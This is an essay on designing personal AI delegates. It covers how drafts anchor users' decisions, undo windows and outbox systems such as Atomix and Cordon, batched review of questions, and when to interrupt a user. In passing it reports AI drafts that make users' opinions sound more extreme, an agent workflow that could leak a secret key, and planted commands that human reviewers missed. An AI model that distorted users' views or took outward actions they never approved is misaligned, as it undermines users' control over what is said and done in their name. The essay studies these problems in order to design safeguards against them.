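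This differs from approving a request without looking, the habit that develops when prompts pile up. The doctor with the hair-washing answer knew what he thought and could have said it, but he let a different answer stand. Users of a personal delegate will often be in the same position. A reply that agrees to lunch at noon is not completely wrong for someone who would have suggested one o'clock, and most people would let it go. Whether that is a loss of control or a sensible way to save effort depends on how much the hour matters to them, which the delegate can't tell from the fact that they pressed "send".

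The doctors did correct some plain errors. One draft answered no to a question about whether surgeons put a needle in the eye, and the doctor changed it to yes. But an edit rate, like an approval rate, doesn't measure how many mistakes people miss, since a doctor who trims a wordy answer may still overlook a wrong dose. Suppose the delegate writes 12 email drafts a week and gets about 1.2 wrong, and its user edits 23.6% of them, or almost three. Those edits could fix every mistake only if the user chooses to edit the drafts that contain them.

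The errors that users miss in a draft can be serious. In one simulation that Hu and colleagues review, about 7% of the draft replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients posed a risk of severe harm or death.

The eye doctors accepted three-quarters of their drafts unchanged, while clinicians in the American trials used a fifth at most. The eye doctors were answering general questions in an experiment, with a later model and no individual patient to consider. The clinicians in the live trials were writing to people whose histories they knew, and they were free to ignore the drafts. As a personal delegate gets to know its user, its drafts may well go from mostly unused to mostly accepted. The early ones will waste some reading time, and the later ones will be good enough that the user reads them less critically.

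### When the draft states the user's own view

Most of the hospital drafts dealt with questions that the doctor could answer better than the model, so the doctor could check the model's answer. A personal delegate often drafts statements of what its user wants or thinks, which are harder to check. People tend to stay close to the starting point they are given, an effect psychologists call anchoring, and a draft gives them a complete answer to start from.

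*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of how AI drafting affects stated opinions. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each considered three political proposals. For each proposal, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph. An AI model then received the rating, the bullet points or the paragraph, and wrote its own paragraph on the person's behalf. The researchers told people to edit it until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people read the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them, and rated the writers.

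People edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, close to the eye doctors' rate, and most of their edits were minor. Yet the AI's text made the same writers seem more extreme to readers, by 4.5 points out of 100, and more confident, by 7.8 points. It also made them seem better educated and less angry. Most of the writers had said they did not want AI to make their political views look more extreme.

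People choosing between the two paragraphs preferred the AI's in 63% of cases. About half of those who preferred it said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. They may sometimes have been right, since a person can hold a firm view and express it weakly. The study uses the writer's own paragraph as the standard, so it can't distinguish distortion from clearer expression. Still, the shift went in the same direction with all three AI models tested, which is hard to explain if the models were only stating each person's view more clearly.

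In a follow-up, people had to acknowledge a warning, for example that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme, but they edited no more than before. Telling the model to preserve the person's position didn't help either. Picking the paragraph closest to the writer's likely position from several candidates cut the exaggeration by about half, but people liked those paragraphs less. A company that trains its delegate on which drafts users accept would therefore have a reason to keep the exaggeration.

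The distortion depended on how much people told the model. Across the 20 qualities that readers scored out of 100, it averaged 10.5 points when the model had only the agreement rating, 10.2 when it had bullet points, and about 5 or 6 when it had a full paragraph. A delegate that drafts from a prediction has less to work from than any of these, because the user hasn't yet said anything about the matter.

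Editing a draft may change what users privately believe as well as how they come across. *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (2026) cites earlier experiments, by Arnold and colleagues in 2018 and Jakesch and colleagues in 2023, in which autocomplete suggestions influenced people's thinking and behaviour. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), an experiment with 2,004 people, participants only read the AI text, but those who saw a summary above or among their search results still moved towards its position on a disputed issue. They weren't editing text to send in their own name, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But a first-person draft is at least as personal as a search summary, and the user has less reason to suspect that it is slanted.

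Suppose a colleague asks the user to join a committee. The user has agreed to such requests before but is undecided about this one. The delegate predicts a yes and drafts "I'd be delighted to join". Nothing in the draft is false, because the user has not yet decided. The user reads it, finds it plausible and sends it. Without the draft, they might have asked how many meetings there were. The delegate then records another acceptance and predicts the next yes with greater confidence, although its own prediction may have helped produce the choice that appears to confirm it.

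### Users without a draft

People also make mistakes when they write for themselves. Sharma and colleagues had other doctors, who didn't know how the answers had been written, rate them all. The raters judged 14 of the answers written from scratch to be harmful, against 7 in the direct-editing group and 5 of those that doctors revised by instruction. The answers that started from a draft were also more accurate and more complete. Doctors writing on their own tended to write only about 90 characters per answer and left things out. One told a patient that bed rest was unnecessary and they could resume their daily activities, which the raters considered inaccurate and potentially harmful.

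People also leave messages unanswered. In the New York study, 80% of the patient messages got no reply, even though the system had drafted one for each of them. Some may not have needed a reply. But a draft can help a user promptly answer an invitation they would otherwise have neglected, even if the wording is warmer than they would have chosen.

These points apply most strongly where there is a right answer that other people can judge, as when two eye doctors assess whether advice about bed rest is harmful. A draft can leave the user better off on facts, dates and polite phrasing, even when they edit little. But only the user can say whether they want to join the committee, so no outside standard could show that the delegate's draft was better than the user's own decision. When a choice depends on what the user wants, a draft mainly saves time, and they risk approving an answer to a question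 they never considered.

### Drafting after the decision

The delegate can ask for the user's decision before drafting a reply. It shows the colleague's request with three buttons (accept, decline, ask for details), so the user chooses without relying on a finished draft, and then it writes the reply. This takes a few seconds longer, so it makes sense only where the delegate's prediction of the user's choice is uncertain or the commitment is large. It protects the user's decision better than it protects their tone. In Röttger and colleagues' study, models wrote from a rating, a list of reasons or a paragraph that the person had supplied, and still made people sound surer of their position than they did in their own words.

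Drafts should also be short. In Groningen, replies based on the shortest group of drafts took a median of 117 seconds in total, compared with 198 for those based on the longest. One of the eye doctors complained of "a maze of information" in the AI's answers, and when doctors edited drafts, they mostly cut text. A user is also less likely to miss an unwanted promise in a three-line reply. If a draft has to be long, the delegate can mark the parts that commit the user to something, such as dates, sums and promises.

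When a message matters a great deal to the user, the delegate can let them write it and only comment on it. *AnchoredAI* (2025) compared an ordinary chat window with a system that attaches AI comments to particular passages of the writer's own text. With the attached comments, people pasted in fewer words, changed less of their document and felt more in control, and their revisions were of similar quality. But feeling in control is weak evidence by itself that the user made the decisions. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), people who relied heavily on AI drafts and made only small edits also felt that the work was theirs.

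The delegate can learn little about its user's wishes from a draft sent unedited or from a habitual approval. An edit is better evidence of what the user wants, such as when they change "I'd be delighted" to "I could do this until June". To test its predictions, the delegate can occasionally ask for the user's decision before showing a draft, and compare the answer with what it expected.

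## When can a delegate act first and let the user undo it?

A draft does nothing until the user approves it. If the user spends the day on a plane, the reply to Dana about the free seat stays unsent, and Dana may give the seat to someone else. With an undo window, the delegate acts first, and the user has a set time to stop or reverse the action. In principle the user has to act only on mistakes, though they still have to find them.

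The protection this gives depends on what "undo" means, because people use the word for three different mechanisms.

### Holding back, restoring and compensating

In an email program, "undo send" usually works because the program waits some seconds after the user presses "send" before sending the message, and "undo" takes it out of the queue. This is a staged effect, an outward effect that the system holds back until some condition is met. Nobody outside has received anything, so cancelling leaves no trace.

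Restoring means putting back what was there before, as when the user returns a calendar entry to its old time, although the change was real for a while. With compensation, the original action stays on the record and a second one offsets it. For example, a shop refunds a purchase, or a hotel cancels a room and keeps a fee.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: the system has a full record of it, whoever is acting can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed version. Changing a private reminder meets all three conditions, but moving a meeting with five guests fails the third as soon as one guest reads the new time.

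Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that AI agents can call into five classes, and proposed a policy for each:

| Class | Proposed policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Act | 333 |
| Restorable | Act, then notify | 31 |
| Compensable at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a budget agreed in advance | 18 |
| Hard to recover without a person or an outside process | Ask every time | 39 |
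| Irreversible | Never act alone | 115 |

Of the 203 tools that change something, 31 (15%) are labelled "restorable", meaning the agent may act first and report afterwards, and 57% are labelled irreversible. These labels are drafts and may be too generous. When Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI's help, 75 of the 148 ratings matched the draft and 67 were stricter. The sample included all 31 "restorable" tools, but the review put only two tools in that class. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change. The scheme ignores incidental notifications, so moving a meeting can count as restorable even though every guest gets an email.

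### One booking, step by step

A single errand can need all three mechanisms. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, give the example of an agent that books a holiday. In a shortened version, it reserves a hotel, puts a hold on a flight and emails a confirmation to the user's travelling companion. The flight hold is refundable, the hotel charges a cancellation fee, and nobody can recall the email. Their system, Atomix, separates running a tool from settling its effects:

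1. The agent reserves the hotel. The hotel records a real reservation, and Atomix notes how to cancel it.
2. The agent places the flight hold and gets a real confirmation. Atomix notes how to release the hold.
3. The agent "sends" the email. Atomix keeps it and tells the agent that it is in the queue.
4. When the agent has finished, Atomix closes the list of effects and checks that no earlier work on the same reservations is still under way.
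5. If everything is in order, the reservations stand and Atomix sends the email. If a step has failed, it cancels the reservations in reverse order and discards the email.

If the flight falls through and the hotel charges a $30 cancellation fee, the user loses $30, and Atomix reports the fee as something it couldn't undo. The companion never receives a confirmation for the cancelled trip. The hotel does see the reservation in the meantime, because the agent needs a real one to continue booking.

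An undo window would fit between steps 4 and 5. Atomix doesn't wait for a person there by default, but it accepts extra checks before it settles, and a developer could add one that gives the user four hours to object. The window can't outlast the reservations, so if the airline drops the hold after two hours, the user has at most two hours to object.

The order also matters when an errand has two irreversible steps, such as paying for a non-refundable ticket and announcing the trip. Atomix has to release them one after the other, and if the second fails, it can't undo the first. Mohammadi and colleagues note that no system of this kind can avoid the problem unless the outside services cooperate. The delegate should therefore pay for the ticket before announcing the trip.

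### Why compensation alone is not enough

The idea of planned compensation comes from databases. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long job into a sequence of transactions, called a saga, so that it wouldn't tie up records that shorter jobs needed. The database would either complete all the transactions or run compensating transactions to make up for the ones it had completed. The drawback is that other users can see and use the results of the early steps before the whole job is finished.

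Undoing an action afterwards works badly for email, because no compensating transaction can make the recipient forget the message. Mohammadi and colleagues tested several systems with 500 emails that should not have gone out, for example because another step failed. A system that relied on compensation sent 400 of them, and one that restarted from saved checkpoints sent 200. Atomix, which holds emails back, sent none. Two other methods that hold emails back also sent none, but they needed more code for each tool. In a parallel test, all the systems delivered the 500 valid emails. When the researchers deliberately gave Atomix the wrong label for the email tool, it sent 300 of the invalid emails, so the protection depends on someone classifying every tool correctly.

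Atomix also recovers well from technical failures. In customer-service tasks for an online shop, where each tool call had a 30% chance of failing, it finished 57% of tasks cleanly, compared with 0–7% for most alternatives. Restarting from checkpoints did about as well, at 53%. The 30% failure rate is a stress test, well above what a delegate would normally encounter. Delegates also typically make a different kind of mistake, in which every tool works but the result is wrong, such as an email accepting a dinner invitation that the user wanted to decline.

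### Checking the whole errand before it takes effect

Cordon, a system described by Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), makes local changes in a separate copy and holds outward actions in an outbox. Even if every step worked, it releases them only if the errand as a whole satisfies the user's current intent, the authority the user has given and the system's policy. Because this check happens at the moment of release, a user who writes "don't tell Dana yet" at two o'clock should be able to stop an email the delegate wrote at noon.

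Cordon tracks which results went into which later steps, so it can catch problems like the one with the auditor and the invoice rows. In its main example, an agent reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable, but together they could leak the key.

Chen and colleagues ran 45 risky workflows, and without protection the harmful effect went through in all of them. Stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14 in time, detected 5 too late and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers built the workflows around the kinds of risk Cordon checks for, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how it would handle risks they didn't foresee. Cordon also took up some of the user's attention. When the policy was to approve whatever it flagged, the 45 workflows produced 45 approval requests, and the average task took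 22.7% longer.

Cordon's rollback took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could resume its work in all 15 trials. A standard restore command in Git, the version-control program, left a median of 73 differences behind and failed in all 15 trials. But these figures are for local files. Once an email has left the outbox, Cordon can only record that it was sent and support a correction.

For a personal delegate, intent is the hardest of the three conditions to check, for the same reason that an automated reviewer has trouble spotting unwanted actions. A message accepting an invitation from the host the user has been avoiding could pass all three checks.

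### Preparing the way back

A system may have to prepare for an undo before it acts, because some actions destroy the information needed to reverse them. In CoAgent, a system for several agents working at once (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), every tool that changes something has three parts. "Prepare" saves whatever the reversal will need, "exec" carries out the action, and "reverse" restores the earlier state. A calendar tool built this way would save the old time, guest list and notes before moving a meeting.

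Some tools' actions can't be undone, and Lyu and colleagues give external mail and payments as examples. CoAgent marks these tools as unrecoverable and doesn't run them until every agent ahead in the queue has finished.

On ten pairs of conflicting tasks, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one after another, and came within 5% of that method's correctness. Agents without coordination got 13% of trials right. In a separate test on server maintenance, a tool-building agent produced 12 tools that make changes, all with a working reversal. Agents that used the tools built so far, and could request more, solved 63 of 71 tasks, compared with 45 for agents with an open command line. Lyu and colleagues attribute the difference to the tool list, which pointed the agents towards likely faults, so the higher score isn't evidence for the value of undo.

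CoAgent deletes the saved information when a session's work becomes final, but a personal delegate would have to keep it until the user's undo window closes. A reversal also has to work in the program the user has. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing half-written text and then reopened them. In the versions they tested, Chromium and Firefox restored text in a plain text box but Safari did not, and none of the three restored text in a formatted editor.

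Saving the earlier state may not spare the user many questions. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless agent runs under their own policy, which produced 1,904 requests for approval. Backing up each file before the agent added to it eliminated only one request, because only one addition met the conditions for a private, restorable change.

A stricter design blocks any action that can't be undone. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six models on airline, retail and telecom tasks. Before each action that would change something, the system looks for a sequence of steps that would reverse it, scores the sequence by its weakest step, and blocks the action if the score is below 0.8. Average task scores rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. Four of the six models did better on airline tasks, but the stronger models often did worse. One of these, gpt-oss-120B,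 fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on retail tasks. Many things people want done are irreversible, so a delegate that always refused them would be safer but much less useful.

Little research has been done so far on undo for agents. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. It found a rollback mechanism in only 27, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. None of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required. The collection isn't exhaustive, but the review included a specific search for work on rollback, so a lack of searching is unlikely to explain the shortage.

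The 27 also include systems that only reset an agent's memory. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a system can always trim an agent's context but can only partly undo the agent's effects on the outside world. If a delegate accepted a dinner invitation and then reset only its memory, it would forget having accepted, but the host would still expect the user.

### How long the window should be

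An undo-send delay of 30 seconds suits someone who has just pressed "send", because they are looking at the screen and often spot a mistake as the message disappears. A delegate's user may be asleep or in a meeting, and could miss a window that short.

Suppose the user checks on the delegate at random times, every three hours on average. The chance that they check at least once in a window of t hours is 1 − e^(−t/3), where e is about 2.718. The table also shows the result for the earlier example of accepting a meeting invitation, where the delegate needed to be 90% sure before sending without asking. As before, a wrong acceptance has a utility of 0.8 if the user reverses it and 0 if they don't.

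| Window | Chance that the user looks in time | Certainty needed if the user notices every mistake they look at | Certainty needed if they notice half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.3% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 hour | 28% | 87% | 89% |
| 4 hours | 74% | 76% | 86% |
| 24 hours | Over 99.9% | 50% | 83% |

A 30-second undo window makes almost no difference to what the delegate may do. A day-long window helps a great deal, but only if the user notices the mistakes. Someone who scrolls through forty entries may still miss the wrong one, even after looking at them all.

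Real users are more likely to check at some hours than others. If the delegate acts at 11 p.m. and allows four hours, the window closes at 3 a.m. and the user has almost no chance of stopping the action. The delegate should count only the hours when its user is normally awake, or keep the window open until after their usual morning check. Even then, a user who doesn't object before the window closes hasn't necessarily consented.

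A longer window has different drawbacks for each mechanism. A staged effect delays every action, including the correct ones. In the example week, the delegate writes 12 emails and gets about 1.2 of them wrong. If it holds each one for four hours and the user notices half of the mistakes they look at, the user will stop about 0.44 wrong emails a week, or roughly one every sixteen days. The other emails all go out four hours late. That may be acceptable for a reply to a newsletter editor, but not for an answer to "are you free for lunch today?"

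With restoration, the action takes effect at once and the undo window runs afterwards, so there is no such delay. A delegate can easily keep the old version of a private calendar for weeks. With compensation, the other party usually sets the deadline for undoing the action. If a hotel allows free cancellation until noon on Wednesday, the delegate needs to tell the user about the booking well before then.

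### How often people use a right to reverse

Consumer law has long used undo windows, called cooling-off periods, during which a buyer can cancel a contract. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's Cooling-Off Rule requires door-to-door sellers to tell buyers that they can cancel a sale of more than $25 within three business days.

Few people seem to use cooling-off rights. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* (2009) estimated, from a survey of 1,500 people in the Australian state, that about 8% of consumers had used one in the previous two years, though 91% considered cooling-off periods an important safety net. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014) surveyed businesses, which overwhelmingly reported that buyers rarely or never cancelled. The article concludes that this finding, together with studies from the 1960s and 1980s, strongly suggests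 that written notices of the right are of little or no value to consumers.

These figures don't show what share of regretted purchases were cancelled, because nobody counted the ones that people regretted but kept. Most buyers may have been content with what they bought. A delegate can make cancelling easier by offering a single button, whereas in Victoria it generally took a written notice and sometimes a fee. But a buyer at least knows that they have signed something, while a delegate's user may not know that there is anything to cancel.

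Even among people who had bought something with a cooling-off period, a third were unaware of it at the time. Others believed in a right they didn't have, with 57% thinking that a cooling-off period applied to property bought at auction. A delegate's user could make the same mistake about a non-refundable ticket, so each entry in the delegate's log should state whether the user can still reverse the action, until when and at what cost.

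How buyers learn of the right to cancel also affects whether they use it. Consumer Affairs Victoria cites a survey on timeshares in which twice as many people were likely to cancel if the notice was prominent. The 2014 article found evidence that buyers were more likely to cancel if the seller also told them about the right in person. In Victoria, people who cancelled often did so just after signing or just before the period ran out. This suggests that a delegate should remind the user a second time shortly before the undo window closes. Each reminder interrupts the user, though, so the delegate should keep them for actions where a mistake would be serious.

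Under Victorian law, the buyer's ten days to cancel a telephone sale started when they received the documents. If the seller failed to send them within five days, the buyer had six months to cancel. A delegate could similarly start the undo window when the user opens the notice, at least for changes it can reverse. If it did this with a held email, the email wouldn't go out until the user had opened the notice, so the user would in effect be approving each email.

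### What undo cannot restore

Restoring an earlier version can erase later work. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with files that an agent had edited and someone else had then changed. Restoring the whole file erased the later changes in all eight tests. A more careful method removed only the agent's edit when the two changes were in different paragraphs. When both were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. Similarly, a user who resets their calendar to Monday's version would lose a dentist appointment they added on Tuesday. The delegate should reverse only the wrong change and, if a later change depends on it, ask the user.

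Others may also have relied on the mistake. Lyu and colleagues recorded a case in which one agent was replacing a faulty version of some software while a second agent was setting up a new copy. The second agent read the faulty version just before the first one replaced it. Both agents reported success, but the new copy was faulty. CoAgent deals with this by ranking the agents in a fixed order at the start. When an agent changes something that a lower-ranked agent has already read, CoAgent tells the lower-ranked agent, which then decides whether it needs to redo anything. It decided wrongly in 5 of 100 trials.

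People outside the system get no such message unless the delegate sends one. Suppose it wrongly moves a meeting to Friday, and Dana pays for a childminder that day. Moving the meeting back corrects the calendar but doesn't return Dana's money. So the delegate needs to track who has seen each change and draft an explanation for them when the user reverses it. Sending the explanation is also an outward action, so the user should see it first.

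Waghmare and Sufi class a message to an outsider as irreversible even if the sender can delete it, because the recipient may already have read it. Taking a message back can also reveal something. For example, a host who receives an acceptance and then a withdrawal an hour later may conclude that the user had a better offer. Telling the host that an AI made the mistake might help, but it also reveals that the user lets software answer their invitations.

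## Can questions wait for a periodic review?

When a mistake would be hard to undo, the delegate can also put the decision off. Under batched review, the delegate lists questions that can wait for the user's next session, say on Sunday evening, and carries on with work that doesn't depend on the answers. This works for a magazine renewal due next month but not for an invitation to lunch today.

*The Decision Packet* (2026), a software practitioner's account of working with AI agents, describes what happens without such a list. One of the writer's agents checked some websites for broken links and fixed most of them itself, but 14 needed a human decision. The agent asked about these in chat, one at a time, and stopped work after each question until the writer answered. All 14 questions were reasonable, but each time the writer had to work out which page was involved and what the alternatives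 were.

A delegate that saves its questions can keep looking for the answers. In the model from *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, an agent may keep searching after it has asked, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. In one worked case, it asks at once, then keeps searching while the person is unavailable, stopping after five failed searches. Adding a question to a list doesn't interrupt anyone, so the penalty for asking is close to zero and the delegate should list each question as soon as it comes up. If the delegate later finds the answer in an old email, it can remove the question before the user sees it.

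### What a batch saves

Suppose the delegate is unsure about 12 of its 40 actions in a week. Each time it interrupts, the user needs 3 minutes to regain context, then 1 minute to decide each question. Answering the 12 questions separately takes 12 × (3 + 1) = 48 minutes. Answering them in one session takes 3 + (12 × 1) = 15 minutes, because the user regains context only once.

The drawback is delay. If questions come up evenly over the week, each one waits half the interval between sessions on average.

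| Schedule | User's time per week | Average wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ask each question at once | 48 minutes | None, if the user answers immediately |
| Review every day | 33 minutes | 12 hours |
| Review twice a week | 18 minutes | 1¾ days |
| Review once a week | 15 minutes | 3½ days |

Two sessions a week take only 3 minutes more than one and halve the wait, so a weekly review is rarely the best choice.

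The 15 minutes is also a best case. Answering the questions in one session saves the user from repeatedly losing their place in their work, but they still have to regain the background for each new subject. If the 12 questions cover four subjects, and each subject takes 3 minutes to get into, the session takes 24 minutes.

Some questions also depend on the answers to others. The delegate can't ask which hotel the user wants until it knows which weekend they are travelling. With a weekly review, the weekend question waits three and a half days on average, and the hotel question then waits another full week. The delegate can avoid the second wait by listing, with the first question, the hotel it would book for each possible weekend.

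### Which questions can wait

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly an answer loses its value. Agents worked on 84 tasks, each missing a piece of information that they received partway through. The table shows the results for a set of short tasks using online tools. A task counts as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

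| When the agent got the information | Solved, goal missing | Solved, data source missing |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent that learned the goal late did no better than one that never learned it. The samples are small, with 18 combinations of task and model for goals and 28 for data sources, and the pattern was weaker in other settings. In a simulated company, the timing of an answer about the goal made no clear difference. In code repair, even an answer at the 90% point helped, as agents solved 71% of tasks with it and 46% without it.

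The agents in this experiment couldn't ask for the missing information, so they kept working without it. The results therefore show the harm from guessing more than the harm from waiting. If a delegate saves a question for Sunday, it should also leave the work that depends on the answer until then.

The delegate should ask questions about the goal at the beginning. If the user says "plan something for Mum's birthday", it should ask straight away whether they mean a dinner or a trip, while they are still thinking about it. The choice of restaurant can go on the list. Agents may not get this timing right on their own. In a separate test by Gulati and colleagues, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through the task, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked any. Both models are about a year old.

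### When to check a long errand

With a long errand, the delegate also has to decide whether the user should check the work before it is finished. Zhou and colleagues began by watching eight people use commercial agents for tasks such as booking travel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Most followed the same cycle:

1. **Confirm.** The user compares the result with what they wanted.
2. **Diagnose.** If it looks wrong, they go through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake.
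3. **Correct.** They tell the agent what to do differently.
4. **Redo.** The agent repeats the work from the faulty step onwards.

The researchers turned this cycle into a model that finds the schedule of checks with the lowest expected time. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. Let c be the time for a check, d the time to inspect one step during diagnosis, and r the time to redo one step. P is the probability that steps i + 1 to j are all correct, and F(m) is the probability that the first mistake is at step m. V(i) is the expected time still needed from step i under the best schedule. The expected time with the next check at j is then:

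T(i, j) = c + P × V(j) + Σ F(m) × [d × (m − i) + r × (j − m + 1) + V(m − 1)]

The sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j. If all the steps are correct, the errand continues from j. If the first mistake is at m, the user inspects the steps up to m, the agent redoes everything from m to j, and the errand continues from m − 1, the last step known to be correct. V(i) is the smallest value of T(i, j) over all possible next checks. The computer works backwards from the last step, after which the remaining time is zero. The full equation also includes the time to explain each correction, which doesn't affect where the checks go.

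Zhou and colleagues illustrate the model with a five-step task whose steps succeed 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85% of the time. Checking, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time, say a minute. Solving the equation gives a schedule with checks after steps 2 and 5, which has an expected total of 7.5 minutes. The expected total would be 9.7 minutes with a single check at the end and 9.0 minutes with a check after every step. These totals exclude the agent's first run through the steps, which takes the same time under any schedule.

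In the study of 48 people, the time per task fell by 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229. Checks cut task time by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Each check took 38% less time than a single check at the end, since the user had fewer steps to consider.

The schedules assumed the error rates of earlier agents, whose steps each succeeded between 87.5% and 93% of the time. At those rates, only about a third of tasks would have been free of mistakes. In the study itself, six of each participant's seven trials contained a mistake. If every step in the five-step example succeeds 99% of the time, the best schedule is a single check at the end. That takes 1.35 minutes, compared with 5.15 minutes for checking every step. In a simulation by Zhou and colleagues, a single check at the end was also best for a 16-step task with the same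 success rate per step.

Current models can be at least that reliable on simple steps. In a test for *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, agents running on gpt-6.1-sol extracted price quotes, calculated costs and chose suppliers, and all 1,920 results were correct. But the agents were given exactly the data they needed for each step, which made the work easier than finding a train on a crowded website.

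The saving may also be smaller for a delegate's user than for the participants, who spent 78% of their time waiting for the agent to work. A user who does something else meanwhile doesn't lose that time, but each check interrupts them. If regaining context adds 3 minutes to every check in the five-step example, a single check at the end becomes the best schedule even at the original error rates. It takes 16.6 minutes, slightly less than the 16.8 with an extra check after step 2.

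The model counts only time and assumes that the agent can redo any step. A delegate can't redo a non-refundable booking, so even an accurate delegate needs a check before that step. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions. The model also assumes that users find the mistake when they look, but they missed it in 5 of the 40 early trials.

### How often to deliver questions

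Evidence on batching interruptions comes mainly from studies of phone notifications. In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (2019), Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues randomly assigned 237 people in India to two weeks of receiving notifications as usual, every hour, three times a day (at 9 a.m., 3 p.m. and 9 p.m.), or not at all.

People who got their notifications in three batches a day unlocked their phones about a third less often than people on the usual schedule. They also reported less stress, better concentration and more control over their phones. Hourly batches made people feel less interrupted but otherwise had little effect. People who got no notifications were more anxious than those on the usual schedule.

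With three batches a day, however, participants felt more strongly that they were missing important notifications, scoring 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.74 on the usual schedule. They could open any app to look for a message, but the experiment delayed every notification, even urgent ones.

The evidence is only suggestive. Most of the outcomes were self-reported, and the researchers tested many of them without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so some differences may be due to chance. *For whom and under what circumstances does email message batching work?* describes the evidence on email batching as mixed. Saved questions also always call for a decision, unlike notifications, which often need no reply.

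The best frequency for batching notifications may not suit a delegate's questions. If the user reviewed them three times a day, the delegate's 12 questions a week would be spread over 21 sessions, leaving almost nothing to batch. The user should still be able to open the list at any time and decide which questions never wait. Daywise, a notification app developed at Duke University, offered similar controls. According to Android Police's *Daywise schedules your notifications to help you chill out* (2019), users could mark some notifications as instant, exempt particular contacts and pause batching for a few hours.

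### Waiting for a free moment, up to a limit

Some questions can't wait until Sunday but can wait until the user finishes a phone call. Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani, in *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, studied bounded deferral, a method for such cases. If the user is busy when a message arrives, the system holds it until they are free, but interrupts them if they are still busy after a set time.

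The limit can be short. The researchers analysed the computer activity of 113 Microsoft employees over three working days, using each employee's own rules for when they counted as busy. The 4,803 busy periods lasted 43 seconds on average, and most ended within a minute or two. The researchers also calculated that, over a week, a four-minute limit would have cut the email alerts arriving during busy periods from 20 to 4 for one employee and from 80 to none for another. This calculation was based on logs, so it doesn't show how people would have felt about the delays.

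Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, derive the best limit. Let c be the cost of interrupting a busy user and f(t) the loss from a delay of t minutes. In the version of their model that is easiest to solve, the user becomes free at a constant rate λ, so the chance that they are still busy after t minutes is e^(−λt). The expected cost of setting the limit at t is:

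W(t) = (c + f(t)) × e^(−λt) + ∫ λe^(−λs) f(s) ds, with s running from 0 to t

The first term covers a user who stays busy until the limit and is both delayed and interrupted. The integral covers a user who becomes free earlier and is only delayed. The slope of W is e^(−λt) × (f′(t) − λc), where f′(t) is the loss from one more minute of delay. The expected cost therefore falls as long as f′(t) is less than λc.

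Suppose an interruption takes 3 minutes of the user's time, and the user becomes free after 10 minutes on average. Then λc is 3/10, or 0.3. The delegate should keep waiting as long as each further minute of delay does less harm than losing 0.3 minutes (18 seconds) of the user's time.

For example, an airline might hold a seat until 3 p.m. Waiting does almost no harm until shortly before then, so the delegate should wait for the user to have a free moment and interrupt at about 2:50 if none has come. After 3 p.m. the seat is gone and further delay does little extra harm. If the seat matters little, waiting until the user is free may therefore do less harm than interrupting, even if the seat is lost.

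If a question on the delegate's list needs an answer before the next session, the delegate should ask it separately, at the user's first free moment before the deadline.

### The temptation to approve everything

The main objection to batched review is that users may be tempted to approve a long list all at once. The tool described in *The Decision Packet* has a "Take all remaining" button that accepts the recommendation on every undecided row, even rows hidden by a filter. In the article's invented example, an engineer has 11 software upgrades to review. If the engineer filtered the list to show only the routine ones and pressed the button, they would also approve an upgrade to the payments service, which is under a freeze.

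Fatigue could have the same effect even without a button. A list of 12 items is much shorter than the sessions in Anthropic's study of planted commands, but testers in that study missed most of the commands even early in their sessions.

A list has some advantages over scattered requests. It contains the decisions the delegate is least sure about, so a larger share of its proposals are wrong and the user has more reason to read them. If three of the week's four mistakes are among the 12 questions, the user has reason to reject a quarter of the proposals, compared with a tenth if the delegate asked about all 40 actions. A list also shows conflicts between decisions, such as two dinners on the same evening. That may be one reason programmers reject whole plans more often than single commands.

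The delegate can start with the decisions where a mistake would do the most harm and require a separate answer to each. It can then offer "approve all" only for a group in which no mistake would do much harm, such as calendar changes. *The Decision Packet* similarly advises settling the exceptions before accepting anything in bulk, or listing the routine items separately.

**Showing a default with a reason.** The tool marks a recommendation on each row but never selects it in advance, so a row the user skips stays undecided. It also records which answers came from the bulk button. A delegate should treat those answers as weaker evidence of what its user wants. A recommendation, like a draft, can still steer the user, so on matters of taste the delegate may do better to list the options without recommending any.

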